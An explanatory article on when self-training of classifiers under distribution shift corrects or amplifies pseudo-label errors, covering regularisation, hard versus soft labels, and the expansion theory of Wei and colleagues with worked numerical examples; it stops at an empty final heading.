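# When self-training under distribution shift corrects errors and when it amplifies them

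## What is self-training under distribution shift?

Self-training adapts a classifier to new, unlabelled data. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photos into cats and dogs. The classifier predicts a label for each new example, called a pseudo-label, and training then continues on the pseudo-labels as if they were correct. Some of them are wrong, and further training sometimes corrects these mistakes and sometimes reinforces them or adds more.

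The labelled training examples come from the source domain, which is a distribution of inputs and labels. The classifier has to work on the target domain, where only unlabelled inputs are available. A distribution shift is any difference between the two distributions. The classifier's error rate on a domain is the share of examples from that domain that it gets wrong. The target error rate is the one that matters, but nobody can measure it directly without target labels.

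For example, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, trained a model to classify American high-school seniors by gender from yearbook photos taken between 1905 and 1935. It was 98% accurate on other photos from those years but 75% accurate on photos from 1969 to 1973. Self-training on the later photos raised the 75% to only 77%.

Results elsewhere vary widely. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) used self-training to adapt ResNet50, a standard image network, to photos degraded by noise, blur and similar corruptions. The network's error score, scaled against the errors of an older network, fell from 76.7% to 50.5%. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photos on which the same network has zero accuracy by design, every pseudo-label starts out wrong. Self-training raised accuracy there only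 to 0.13%, about the level of random guessing.

*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) explains that unlabelled target data cannot in general reveal an arbitrary change in how inputs and labels are related, so a method must assume something about what the source and target domains share. Any guarantee for self-training therefore depends on that assumption.

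### The loop

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled source examples.
2. Run it on the unlabelled target examples and record its predictions as pseudo-labels.
3. Train a model on the target examples with those pseudo-labels.
4. Let the new model produce fresh pseudo-labels, and go back to step 3.

The teacher is the model that supplies the pseudo-labels, and the student is the model that trains on them. After each round the student becomes the teacher, so the two are often successive versions of one model.

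We write x for an input and w for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With two classes, the true label y is +1 or −1. The model computes a score s for each input, which in a linear model is a weighted sum of the input's features, s = w·x. The sign of s is the prediction, used as the pseudo-label ŷ = sign(s), and its size |s| is the confidence. Source training produces the weights w₀. The first round of self-training uses w₀ to label the target data and finds new weights w₁ that fit those labels, the next round uses w₁ to find w₂, and so on.

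Pseudo-labels can be hard or soft. A hard label names one class, such as "dog", while a soft label gives a probability for each class, such as 70% dog and 30% cat. Training compares the label with the student's probabilities using a loss, which grows as the fit gets worse. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ, where k runs over the classes, qₖ is the probability the teacher's label gives class k, and pₖ is the student's probability for that class. With a soft label of 70% dog, the loss is smallest when the student also gives 70%. With a hard label of "dog", all of q is on that class, so the loss keeps falling as the student's probability for "dog" approaches 1.

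Self-training predates its use under distribution shift. In *Self-Training*, Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) count it among the earliest approaches to semi-supervised learning, where a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one come from the same distribution. Many versions keep only pseudo-labels whose confidence exceeds a threshold, because mistakes are expected to cluster near the boundary between classes, where confidence is low. Amini and colleagues warn that a very high threshold relies heavily on the confidence measure, which may itself be biased. In the corruption experiments of Rusak and colleagues, the threshold made only a modest difference. On the corruptions they set aside for tuning, the error score was 69.5% without adaptation. With hard labels, it was 53.8% with no threshold, 51.9% with a threshold of 0.5 and 52.4% with a threshold of 0.9.

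Versions also differ in whether the source examples stay in the training data and in how often the teacher changes. For example, *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes a method in which a deliberately stable teacher pseudo-labels speech recordings for a second model to train on.

### Entropy minimisation

Entropy minimisation is closely related to the self-training loop but has no labelling step. It trains a model on target inputs to lower the entropy of its predicted class probabilities, which makes its predictions more confident. Entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, measures how undecided those probabilities are. With natural logarithms, it is 0.67 for a 60/40 split, 0.33 for 90/10 and zero for complete certainty.

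The entropy formula is the soft-label loss with the teacher's probabilities q replaced by the student's own p. Rusak and colleagues describe this as an "instantaneous" update of the teacher. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) makes the resemblance exact for linear models with two classes. It replaces the entropy with exp(−|s|), a simpler function of the score s that also peaks at zero and falls away on both sides. For pseudo-labelling, it uses hard labels ŷ and the exponential loss exp(−ŷs), which is small when the score agrees strongly with the pseudo-label. Both procedures use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and both rescale the weights to length one after each step. By Proposition 2.1 of the paper, the two procedures reach the same solution,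 provided that pseudo-labelling refreshes its labels after every gradient step.

To prove this, we hold ŷ fixed and differentiate the pseudo-label loss with respect to the score s, which gives −ŷ exp(−ŷs). At the moment of labelling, ŷ is the sign of s, so ŷs equals |s| and the slope is −sign(s) exp(−|s|), the same as the slope of exp(−|s|). A gradient step on either loss therefore gives the same new weights. The labels are then updated, and the same argument applies to the next step. For a photo with a score of −0.5, both losses have a slope of about 0.61, so a step downhill pushes the score further below zero, whether or not the true label is −1.

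Pseudo-labelling no longer matches entropy minimisation once labels stay in place for longer. Suppose a photo starts with a score of +0.1 and a pseudo-label of +1, and training on other examples moves its score to −0.1. Refreshing the labels would change this photo's label to −1, and training would then push the score further down, whereas keeping the old label would push it back up. The refresh interval can therefore affect which mistakes persist, though Chen and colleagues found broadly similar results either way in their experiments. On an artificial problem, 200 rounds of pseudo-labelling with 50 passes over the data in each raised target accuracy from 95.9% to 97.5%, the same gain as entropy minimisation. On images of coloured digits, longer intervals also improved accuracy, but entropy minimisation reached higher accuracy in the same running time.

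The effect of pseudo-labelling also depends on the loss. Wang and Wibisono (2022), in *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation*, work out what several losses become when hard pseudo-labels replace true ones. The exponential loss becomes exp(−|s|), as above. The squared loss becomes ½(sign(s) − s)², which is smallest when the score is +1 or −1, so it penalises any confidence beyond that point. In a simple model with two classes, they prove that gradient descent with hard labels can get arbitrarily close to the best linear classifier with the exponential loss but not with the squared loss. Pseudo-labelling is therefore equivalent to entropy minimisation only for a particular loss and schedule.

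### Kinds of shift

What self-training can repair also depends on how the target differs from the source.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the rule that connects input to label stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to label cartoons of them. A cat should still be labeled a cat, even though the cartoons look very different from the training photographs.

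Subpopulation shift changes the mix of groups within a class. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a task that separates vehicles from people. The source vehicles are half cars and half motorcycles, while 90% of the target vehicles are motorcycles. A group may also be missing from the source, as when a self-driving car encounters weather that was absent from its training data.

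A change in spurious correlations involves features that predict the label only in the source domain. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the cows in the training photos stand on grass and the camels in desert. A classifier can do well on these photos using the background alone, but it then fails on a cow standing on sand. The background is a spurious feature, and the animal's shape, which predicts the label in both domains, is a signal feature.

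Gradual drift spreads a change out over time. In the yearbook portraits, for example, hairstyles, clothing and image quality change over the decades. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained networks on these portraits up to a cutoff year and tested them on later ones without any adaptation. Their larger convolutional networks, a standard design for images, averaged about 93% accuracy at the cutoff and 79% on the years after it. Gradual drift does provide unlabelled data from the periods between source and target, which gradual self-training uses to adapt to each period in turn.

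These categories overlap, and papers define them differently. *Change is Hard* (2023) treats spurious correlations as one of four basic types of subpopulation shift, on the grounds that cows on sand are a group that was rare in training. Spurious correlations can also violate the definition of covariate shift, which requires the rule from input to label to stay the same. A blurry animal on grass is very probably a cow in the source domain, but this is much less certain in a target domain where camels also graze on grass. Holzinger and Colletti say the yearbook portraits probably mix covariate shift with some change in what a given appearance implies about the label.

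### Scattered and grouped errors

Suppose the teacher labels 100 target photos of dogs, 80 as "dog" and 20 as "cat", an error rate of 20%. Whether training on these labels corrects the errors or amplifies them depends heavily on where the 20 mistakes lie.

Each photo has a neighbourhood, the set of inputs linked to it by small perturbations or data augmentation. Data augmentation means altering an image, for example by cropping or blurring it, without changing what it shows. Many self-training methods encourage input consistency, meaning that the model should give the same prediction for an input and its altered versions. According to Stanford AI Lab's account of the theory, this lets correct pseudo-labels spread to mislabelled neighbours. Suppose each photo has five neighbours among the other 99 and takes the label that most of them carry, as a crude stand-in for training.

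If the 20 mistakes fall at random, a mislabelled photo has on average four correctly labelled neighbours out of five. About 19 of the 20 have a mostly correct set of neighbours, so the rule changes their labels to "dog". It also switches around four of the 80 correctly labelled photos to "cat", because most of their neighbours are mislabelled. The number of mistakes still drops from 20 to about five.

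Suppose the source data contained poodles but no Labradors, and the 20 mislabelled photos are the Labradors. They resemble one another more than they resemble poodles, so all five neighbours of each Labrador are also Labradors labelled "cat". The majority rule changes nothing, however many times it runs. Consistency also discourages a correction, because changing the student's prediction for one Labrador would make it differ from the predictions for that photo's neighbours. If some Labradors had enough poodle neighbours, they could be relabelled "dog" first, and the label could then spread to the others. Theorists describe the necessary links between examples with a condition called expansion, under which any small set of examples has a neighbourhood noticeably larger than itself.

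Grouped mistakes also occur in real training. A tired human annotator may slip on any photo, but a classifier applies one fixed rule to every input, so similar inputs tend to get the same wrong answer. Chen and colleagues note that a source classifier's mistakes under shift depend on the input, and that self-training can reinforce them. *When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) makes this precise for a case where each domain consists of two bell-shaped clusters, one per class. Standard theory about noisy labels assumes that the chance of a wrong label stays below one half, but with pseudo-labels under shift, that chance can approach 1 throughout a region of the input space. A later paper, *Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation* (2026), accepts that self-training can fail this way, but cautions that the proof relies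 on a highly structured model of the shift. The proof shows that a region can be almost entirely mislabelled, but not how common such regions are in practice.

The two teachers in the dog example have the same error rate, but after one round of the same rule, five mistakes remain in one case and 20 in the other. Much of the theory of self-training under shift is about which arrangements of errors self-training corrects.

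## Why would a model change when it is trained on its own predictions?

The majority rule in the dog example overwrites labels directly, whereas real training searches for weights that fit the pseudo-labels. The teacher's weights already fit them, including the mistaken ones, because each pseudo-label is the teacher's own prediction. If the student starts as a copy of the teacher, it is unclear why training should move its decision boundary, the dividing line between the two predicted classes. Kumar and colleagues give two short examples in which the boundary can stay where it was.

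### Scaling up the weights

The first example uses hard labels and a linear model with score s = w·x + b, where b is a constant offset. The loss is the ramp loss r(m), where m is the label times the score. It is 0 when m is at least 1, 1 when m is zero or negative, and 1 − m in between, so a correct prediction still has a positive loss if m is below 1. On the teacher's own pseudo-labels, m equals |s|, so any loss comes from low confidence.

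Suppose the teacher gives three photos scores of 0.2, −0.5 and 2. Their ramp losses are 0.8, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying w and b by 5 turns the scores into 1, −2.5 and 10, and all three losses drop to zero, the lowest possible value. This scaling never changes a score's sign, so the scaled model makes the same prediction as the teacher on every input. For any finite set of examples with no score of exactly zero, dividing the weights and the offset by the smallest |s| also brings every loss to zero without changing any predictions.

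Other boundaries can also reach zero loss if they separate the two pseudo-labelled groups. The student may therefore change, but minimising the loss does not require it to. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, but Stanford AI Lab points out that scaling up the predictions drives it towards zero without moving the boundary. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (2020) makes the same argument for logistic regression, and suggests avoiding this degenerate solution by penalising large weights or stopping training early.

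### Keeping the same probabilities

The second example uses soft labels, for which copying the teacher's probabilities gives the lowest cross-entropy. With two classes, if the teacher gives one of them a probability of q and the student gives it p, the slope of the loss in p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is zero only at p = q. For a label of 70%, the loss is 0.61 if the student also gives 70% and 0.76 if it gives 90%. The teacher's weights give p = q on every input, so they minimise the average loss on any dataset, and gradient descent starting from them leaves them unchanged. Capping the size of the weights doesn't change this if the teacher was trained under the same cap, because its weights already satisfy it.

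A language model that gives "dog" a probability of 70% and samples its answers at random will produce "dog" about 70 times in 100, so its samples amount on average to a soft label. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) finds that training on these samples does not change the model on average if they come from its exact distribution. The usual loop still makes the model steadily more confident because it trains on each batch of samples twice, which accounts for most of the effect, and leaves out the least likely words when sampling. With a single pass and exact sampling, the model's entropy on its own training answers stayed flat.

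### What breaks the tie

Hard labels give the loss a nonzero gradient again, because the loss keeps falling as the student becomes more confident in them. But the student can become more confident just by scaling up its logits, which leaves its predicted labels unchanged, so hard labels alone are not enough.

Regularisation, a constraint or penalty that discourages complicated or extreme solutions, can stop the student from lowering its loss just by scaling up its weights. Kumar and colleagues cap the length of the weight vector w at R. An input's distance from the boundary is |s| divided by the length of w, so under the cap a score of size 1 requires a distance of at least 1/R. The loss reaches zero only if every example is at least that far from the boundary. If the teacher's weights are already at the cap and some examples are too close, the student has to shift or rotate the boundary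 to reduce its loss.

A penalty that enforces input consistency, as in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020), also breaks the tie. Scaling leaves every predicted class unchanged, so it cannot reduce the number of neighbouring inputs that receive different classes.

In ordinary supervised learning, regularisation matters most when data are scarce, because it keeps the model from fitting accidents of a small sample. It matters little when labelled data are unlimited. In self-training, it still matters even with unlimited unlabelled data, because the teacher labels each new example and its predictions already match those labels. The margin of 1/R also helps under shift, because a correctly classified example at least that far from the boundary stays on the correct side if it moves by less than 1/R.

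### Removing one ingredient at a time

Kumar and colleagues tested both ingredients in 2020 with gradual self-training. One task used handwritten digits from MNIST, gradually rotated up to 60 degrees. Another used the yearbook portraits, and a third used two artificial clusters of points that drifted over time.

The image classifiers were small convolutional networks. Their regularisation consisted of dropout, which switches off random units during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs. To isolate the effect of regularisation on self-training, the researchers first trained a source model without it, then either turned it on for the self-training rounds or left it off. In a separate comparison, they kept regularisation and replaced hard labels with the model's probabilities. The table gives average accuracy on the target domain.

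| Self-training method | Artificial clusters | Rotating MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularisation and hard labels | 99.3% | 83.8% | 82.6% |
| Hard labels, no regularisation | 84.6% | 45.8% | 76.5% |
| Regularisation, soft labels | 90.5% | 44.1% | 80.1% |

On the rotated digits, removing either regularisation or hard labels lowers accuracy by almost 40 percentage points. The results on the portraits are less clear. Without regularisation, self-training is barely more accurate than the unadapted source model, which scores 75%. Using soft labels instead of hard ones lowers accuracy by only 2.5 points, and the 90% confidence intervals for the two just overlap.

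Networks trained on soft labels still changed. They scored 44.1% on the rotated digits, while an unadapted model scored about 32% in a companion experiment. Dropout is one plausible reason. It disturbs the student's predictions during training, so the teacher's weights no longer match the soft labels exactly. Dropout and batch normalisation also differ from a cap on the weights, so the experiment supports the need for regularisation more than it supports the specific mechanism in the proof.

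A further experiment tested whether more data could replace regularisation. The researchers rotated the same set of digit images three degrees at a time, up to 60 degrees, so only the angle was new to the model. With 2,000 images, accuracy was 93.1% with regularisation and 55.7% without it. With 20,000 images, the figures were 87.4% and 55.1%. Ten times as much data did not help the unregularised model, and the gap narrowed from about 37 points to 32 only because the regularised model got worse.

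### Can implicit regularisation do the job?

Large networks often generalise well in supervised learning without an explicit penalty. A common explanation is implicit regularisation, in which gradient descent tends to find a relatively simple solution among the many settings of the weights that fit the data. This may have helped the unregularised networks in the 2020 experiments, which improved somewhat with self-training, but it was far from sufficient on the rotated digits.

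Later theory clarifies what implicit regularisation depends on. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) study linear regression, where the model predicts a number and the pseudo-labels are the teacher's exact outputs. Each student trains from scratch on new inputs and takes the smallest weights that fit the pseudo-labels. Suppose the teacher's weights are (3, 1) and the only new input is (1, 0). The pseudo-label is 3, and the smallest weights that produce it are (3, 0). The second weight becomes zero because no example uses it, which improves the student if that weight was noise but removes useful information if it was signal.

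This happens only when the model has more weights than there are examples. Otherwise, in this setting, the examples determine every weight and the student is identical to the teacher. So this form of implicit regularisation fades with more data, unlike the cap on the weights. It also depends on the student starting fresh, because a student that began at (3, 1) would already fit the pseudo-label and would not move. Wu and colleagues found a similar mix of early gains and later losses when they repeatedly retrained a ResNet-50 image network, starting from moderately noisy labels.

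Stopping training early can change the model even with unlimited data. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse a small teacher and an infinitely wide student that starts from zero and trains on the teacher's outputs over the whole input distribution. If trained indefinitely, the student "simply reproduces the teacher". But it learns some components of the outputs much faster than others. If the true pattern lies in the fast components and many of the teacher's mistakes lie in the slow ones, stopping at the right time lets the student learn the pattern without most of the mistakes. In favourable cases, the student's error shrinks like the square of the teacher's.

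Explicit penalties need the right strength too. In *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) train students on a teacher's predictions for fresh inputs, with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The student can beat the teacher or do substantially worse. They cite earlier work showing that a teacher with too strong a penalty cannot gain from this kind of retraining. A small labelled set can identify the best mixture of the two models' predictions, but they prove that unlabelled data and the teacher's outputs alone cannot.

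The case against soft labels is also weaker when the penalty can change between rounds, because the old weights are no longer the best ones under a new penalty, even with soft labels. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata, 2025) retrains a linear classifier on its own predictions, tuning both the penalty and the sharpness of the labels for each round. Most of the improvement came from hard labels removing noise, but soft labels often gave similar gains.

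These results do not settle the question for large classifiers under shift. Most concern regression or linear models, and although Dang and colleagues allow the fresh inputs to come from a different distribution, they still measure error on the teacher's original one. The results do make it hard to treat implicit regularisation as a fixed property of a large network, since it varies with the starting weights, the amount of data and the stopping time.

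### Gains and losses without any shift

A model can change for better or worse even when the new data come from the source distribution. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, study a classifier whose original training labels contain random mistakes. Its weights are the average of each input multiplied by its label, so replacing the labels with the classifier's predictions changes the weights. When the classes are far apart, the classifier correctly labels many examples that came with wrong labels, so retraining uses more accurate labels. In one simulation, this raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. Retraining did not improve accuracy when the classes were closer together. The proof that retraining helps also requires a high rate of label noise and a sample size within a certain range.

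The harmful case from Kumar and colleagues needs only one feature x and a weight limit of 1. For a numerical version, suppose half of all examples are negative, at x = −10. The positive examples are at 0 (10% of all examples), 1 (9%) and 10 (31%). The teacher's boundary is at x = 0.01, so the teacher mislabels the 10% at 0, and its average ramp loss is about 0.10.

The groups at 0 and 1 now have opposite pseudo-labels. Fitting both with full confidence would require scores of −1 and +1, but with a weight of at most 1, their scores can differ by only 1. The lowest loss comes from fitting the larger, mislabelled group instead of the 9%. The boundary therefore moves to 1 or beyond, and the true ramp loss rises to 0.19. If the boundary moves beyond 1, the error rate also rises, from 10% to 19%.

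Swapping the two shares changes each by only one percentage point, but self-training then removes the teacher's mistakes instead of nearly doubling them. With 9% at zero and 10% at one, the correctly labelled group is larger, so the boundary moves the other way. Any position from −9 to 0 fits the pseudo-labels equally well, and every position below 0 classifies all the examples correctly.

One round can thus nearly double the loss, but the loss does not keep doubling if the distribution stays fixed. Proposition 3.8 of the same paper bounds the loss after T rounds by L(T + 1), where L is the initial ramp loss. An initial loss of 0.02 can therefore grow to at most 0.22 after ten rounds, whereas ten doublings would exceed the maximum loss of 1.

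The proof tracks a second quantity, U, the model's loss on its own pseudo-labels, which roughly measures how many examples lie near the boundary. U starts no higher than L, because a model's own labels give it the lowest loss. Each student minimises the loss on the previous model's labels, and switching to its own labels cannot raise that loss, so U never rises. A round of training can add at most U to the true loss, so the true loss increases by at most L each round. This argument fails under distribution shift, because new examples can move close to the boundary and raise U between rounds.

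## When do correctly labelled neighbours overrule wrong pseudo-labels?

In the dog example, a vote among neighbours corrected most of the scattered mistakes but none of the mislabelled Labradors. Wei, Shen, Chen and Ma proved a related result for trained students, including deep networks, in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. They assume that the data satisfy two conditions, expansion and separation, and that the teacher is already mostly correct on the target domain.

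### Expansion and separation

Let B(x) be the set of altered versions of an input x, which contains every augmented version of x that the method allows and every point within a small distance r of one of them. Two inputs are neighbours if their sets overlap, meaning the same altered image could have come from either. The neighbourhood N(V) of a set of examples V contains all the neighbours of its members, including V itself.

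Within one class, let P(V) be the share of the class that falls in V. The class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every set V with P(V) ≤ a has

P(N(V)) ≥ min(c·P(V), 1).

For example, under (0.15, 6)-expansion, any set containing 2% of the dogs has a neighbourhood that contains at least 12% of them, and any set containing 15% has one that contains at least 90%. The definition takes the minimum with 1 because a neighbourhood cannot contain more than the whole class.

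Separation limits the share of examples x for which B(x) contains an input of another class. The separation error μ is an upper bound on this share. A photo of a dog counts towards the share if a tight crop can turn it into a photo of the cat behind the dog.

### An older idea from co-training

Expansion entered this field through co-training, a form of self-training for examples that have two separate sets of features, called views. For a web page, the views can be its own text and the text of the links that point to it. A link that reads "my advisor" suggests a professor's home page, so a classifier for link text can label that page for a second classifier that uses only the page's own text.

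Earlier proofs assumed that the two views were independent given the label. *Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2005) replaced this with a much weaker condition on the positive examples, called expansion. Both classifiers are confident on some of these examples, neither is on others, and exactly one is on the rest. Expansion requires the sets where exactly one is confident to have a total probability of at least a fixed fraction of the smaller of the other two probabilities. One classifier can then keep giving the other new labels until they have covered nearly the whole positive class. Expansion is analogous to conductance in graph theory, which measures how readily a random walk leaves a set of nodes.

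Their proof also assumes that classifiers are never "confident but wrong". To see what happens when this assumption fails, Balcan and colleagues simulated the spread of labels between two views, each with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters. Each cluster in one view had links to three in the other, and 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the links crossed to the wrong class. Positive labels spread exponentially through the positive class and, after a delay, through the negative class too, so overall accuracy rose and then fell. Because wrong labels can spread through good connections as well as right ones can, a theory of self-training also needs separation between the classes and some way to correct mistakes.

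Wei and colleagues treat an example and its neighbour much like two views of the same thing. They drop the assumption that confident labels are right and rely on input consistency to correct the wrong ones.

### The guarantee

Let D be the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the pseudo-label. Let R be the share on which it is inconsistent, meaning that its predicted class changes somewhere in B(x). The student minimises

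(c + 1)/(c − 1) · D + 2c/(c − 1) · R.

With c = 6, the weights are 1.4 on disagreement and 2.4 on inconsistency. Neither D nor R depends on the true labels.

Theorem 4.3 takes a to be the teacher's error rate in its worst class. It requires a to be below 1/3, and it requires sets of up to that size to expand by a factor of more than 3. A set that holds a share a of its class cannot grow more than 1/a times, so c in the formulas is the expansion factor or 1/a, whichever is smaller. The student that minimises the objective then satisfies

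student error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · teacher error + 2c/(c − 1) · μ.

Suppose the teacher mislabels 15% of every class, c is 6 and the separation error is 0.5%. The first term is 0.4 × 15% = 6% and the second is 2.4 × 0.5% = 1.2%, so the student's error is at most 7.2%, less than half the teacher's.

According to Stanford AI Lab, stronger data augmentation raises c by enlarging the neighbourhoods, but it can also raise μ by creating links between classes. With the same teacher, c = 4 and μ = 0.5% give a bound of 11.3%. If stronger augmentation raised c to 6 and μ to 3%, the bound would worsen to 13.2%.

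### Why wrong labels are costly to keep

The proof compares the student with a perfect classifier. In the simplest case, no links join different classes and the student is perfectly consistent. The teacher error is still 15% and c is still 6. The perfect classifier disagrees with the teacher on exactly the teacher's mistakes, so its D is 15%. It is also perfectly consistent, so a student with a D above 15% cannot be the minimiser.

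Now suppose that the student keeps some of the teacher's mistakes, a set V that makes up 5% of the data. By expansion, V has a neighbourhood of at least 30%. A consistent student gives neighbours the same class, so it misclassifies that whole neighbourhood. The teacher mislabelled at most 15% of the data, so at least another 15% has correct pseudo-labels that the student disagrees with. The student also disagrees with the teacher on the 10% of examples whose labels it corrected. Its D is therefore at least 25%, which is higher than if it had corrected V too.

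For a general V and a teacher with error t, the student disagrees with correct pseudo-labels on at least c·P(V) − t of the data and with wrong ones on t − P(V), so D is at least (c − 1)·P(V). Since D cannot exceed t, P(V) is at most t/(c − 1), which is 3% in the example.

The student may also misclassify examples that the teacher got right. These add to D, and there can be at most as many of them as there are mistakes left in V. That allows another 3%, for a total of 6%, which is the first term of the theorem.

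The threshold is 3 because the total, 2t/(c − 1), is smaller than t only if c is greater than 3. At c = 2 the total is 2t, which would allow a student that keeps every mistake and makes an equal number of correct labels wrong. Self-training may still help below the threshold, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The count is also pessimistic because it allows for the student correcting all of the teacher's other mistakes near V, when a perfectly consistent student would have to get them wrong too. Counting them as part of V gives D ≥ t + (c − 2)·P(V), so if the student is perfectly consistent, no mistake survives once c exceeds 2. The theorem itself covers students that give up some consistency to fit the pseudo-labels more closely. Cai and colleagues argue that the teacher's error appears in the bound because of this trade-off, and they remove it by making consistency a strict requirement.

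For students with some inconsistency, Wei and colleagues prove a more general inequality. Under the same expansion condition, every classifier satisfies

error ≤ (c + 1)/(c − 1) · D + 2c/(c − 1) · R − t.

The perfect classifier has D = t and R below μ. The minimiser's objective can be no higher than the perfect classifier's, and substituting these values gives Theorem 4.3. The inequality also applies to the teacher, which never disagrees with itself, so D = 0 and R ≥ t·(c − 1)/c. With c = 6, a teacher that is wrong on 15% of examples must be inconsistent on at least 12.5% of all examples. Expansion thus ensures that a teacher that makes mistakes is also inconsistent, and training can reduce inconsistency without true labels.

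### Learning the classes without a teacher

A companion result, Theorem 3.6, needs only c > 1 and uses no pseudo-labels. The classifier minimises R while keeping the probability of each predicted class above R times the larger of 2 and 2/(c − 1), which stops it from putting everything in one class. Each true class must also have a probability greater than μ times the same factor. The predicted groups have no class names, so the theorem measures error after matching them to the true classes in the best possible way. That error is at most μ times the larger of 2 and c/(c − 1). With c = 1.5 and μ = 0.5%, the bound is 1.5%, provided that every class makes up more than 2% of the data.

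A small expansion factor is enough here because there are no wrong labels to fit. If the classifier splits the dogs into two groups, any c above 1 means that the smaller group has neighbours in the larger one. Some neighbouring dogs then get different predictions, which is penalised, and a classifier that keeps the dogs together avoids that penalty. With pseudo-labels, the penalty also has to be larger than the gain from fitting the teacher's mistakes.

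Theorem 3.6 requires expansion for every set of up to half a class, whereas Theorem 4.3 requires it only for sets up to the teacher's worst error rate. Suppose the dog photos fall into two equal halves with no links between them. Neither half has neighbours outside itself, so neither expands and Theorem 3.6 does not apply. Without labels, a classifier could well treat the halves as different classes. Theorem 4.3 can still apply if the teacher's mistakes are few and have enough correctly labelled neighbours within their own half.

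### An isolated cluster

Suppose 10% of a class forms a cluster with no neighbours outside itself, and the teacher mislabels the entire cluster and nothing else in the class. The cluster's neighbourhood is the cluster itself, which is 10% of the class, but expansion with c = 6 would require 60%. The expansion condition fails for every c greater than 1. Applying the theorem's formula anyway, with c = 6 and μ = 0, would give an error of 4% for this class, but the actual error stays at 10%.

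This is because the objective is lower when the student copies the wrong labels than when it repairs them. A student that copies them has no disagreement and no inconsistency on this class, while one that repairs them is just as consistent but disagrees with 10% of the pseudo-labels, which adds 14 percentage points to the objective within the class. Weighting consistency more heavily doesn't change which solution is better, because both are equally consistent. The mislabelled Labradors were an example. *Trust Functions* (2026) similarly summarises recent theory on strong models trained by weaker ones: students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data allows correction.

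Cai and colleagues object that real classes often contain separate groups, such as breeds of dog, and that the theorem requires every such group to be large. If the teacher's error is 15% and the expansion factor is just above 3, any 15% of the class must have more than 45% of the class in its neighbourhood. A separate group with less than 45% of the class violates this condition. Stanford AI Lab also acknowledges that the analysis works only when each class is fine-grained enough to form one connected piece.

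A weaker version of the theorem in the paper's appendix requires expansion only for sufficiently large subsets of the teacher's mistakes. An isolated breed that the teacher labels correctly therefore doesn't violate the requirement.

### Data that satisfy the conditions

The paper's simplest example has one Gaussian cluster per class in d dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1/√d in every direction. There is no data augmentation, and the radius r is 1/(2√d), so two points are neighbours if they are within 1/√d of each other.

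With d = 10,000, a typical point is about 1 from the centre of its class, and two random points from one class are about 1.4 apart. Neighbours must be within 0.01 of each other, which is small compared with these distances but is one full standard deviation in any single direction. By a classical result on Gaussians, among sets of equal probability, those with a flat boundary have the smallest neighbourhoods. If such a set holds half the class, its neighbourhood extends one standard deviation past the centre and holds 84%. The growth factor is about 1.7, and it is larger for smaller sets, so the class satisfies (0.5, 1.5)-expansion.

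This is enough for Theorem 3.6. For Theorem 4.3, the relevant case is a set that holds 16% of the class, with its boundary one standard deviation below the centre. Moving the boundary up one standard deviation, to the centre, increases the set's share to 50%, a factor of only 3.1. Wei and colleagues therefore triple the radius, which moves the boundary to two standard deviations above the centre. The set then holds 98% of the class, which gives (0.16, 6)-expansion.

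The classes can still be close together. For the original radius, μ is very small even when the centres are only a small multiple of √(log d)/√d apart, where √(log d)/√d is about 0.03 in 10,000 dimensions. Points within a class are much further apart than the centres, so an algorithm that grouped the nearest points together would fail.

A second example resembles images more closely than Gaussian clusters do. Each class is a curved surface, or manifold, that a smooth generator produces from d-dimensional Gaussian inputs. The generator may bend the space and stretch or shrink distances by a factor of up to κ. Close inputs still produce close outputs, so multiplying the original radius by κ preserves (0.5, 1.5)-expansion. The radius stays small relative to the data as long as κ is well below the fourth root of d (for example, 10 when d is 10,000).

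### From the population to a training sample

In all these examples, expansion is a property of the population, meaning every input the distribution could produce, and not of a training sample. Two sampled points from the Gaussian class are about 1.4 apart and neighbours are within 0.01, so almost no training example has a neighbour in the sample. Stanford AI Lab notes that the chance of drawing two neighbours falls exponentially with the dimension. The vote among 100 dog photos could not work with neighbourhoods this small. Methods that compare training examples directly can need a sample that grows exponentially with the dimension.

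A neural network avoids this because the same weights determine its predictions on every input, including the unseen inputs that link one training example to another. Training makes the network consistent around each training example. If that consistency generalises to new inputs, R is small over the whole population, and the population's expansion then lets correctly labelled neighbours overrule wrong pseudo-labels.

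Wei and colleagues bound the gap between sample and population using a margin, which is how far one can disturb every layer of the network before its prediction changes. The population's R is at most the share of training examples with a small margin, plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabelled examples and grows with the size of the weights. They also looked for expansion in generated images, where they could search for neighbours outside a fixed sample.

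### Adding consistency in practice

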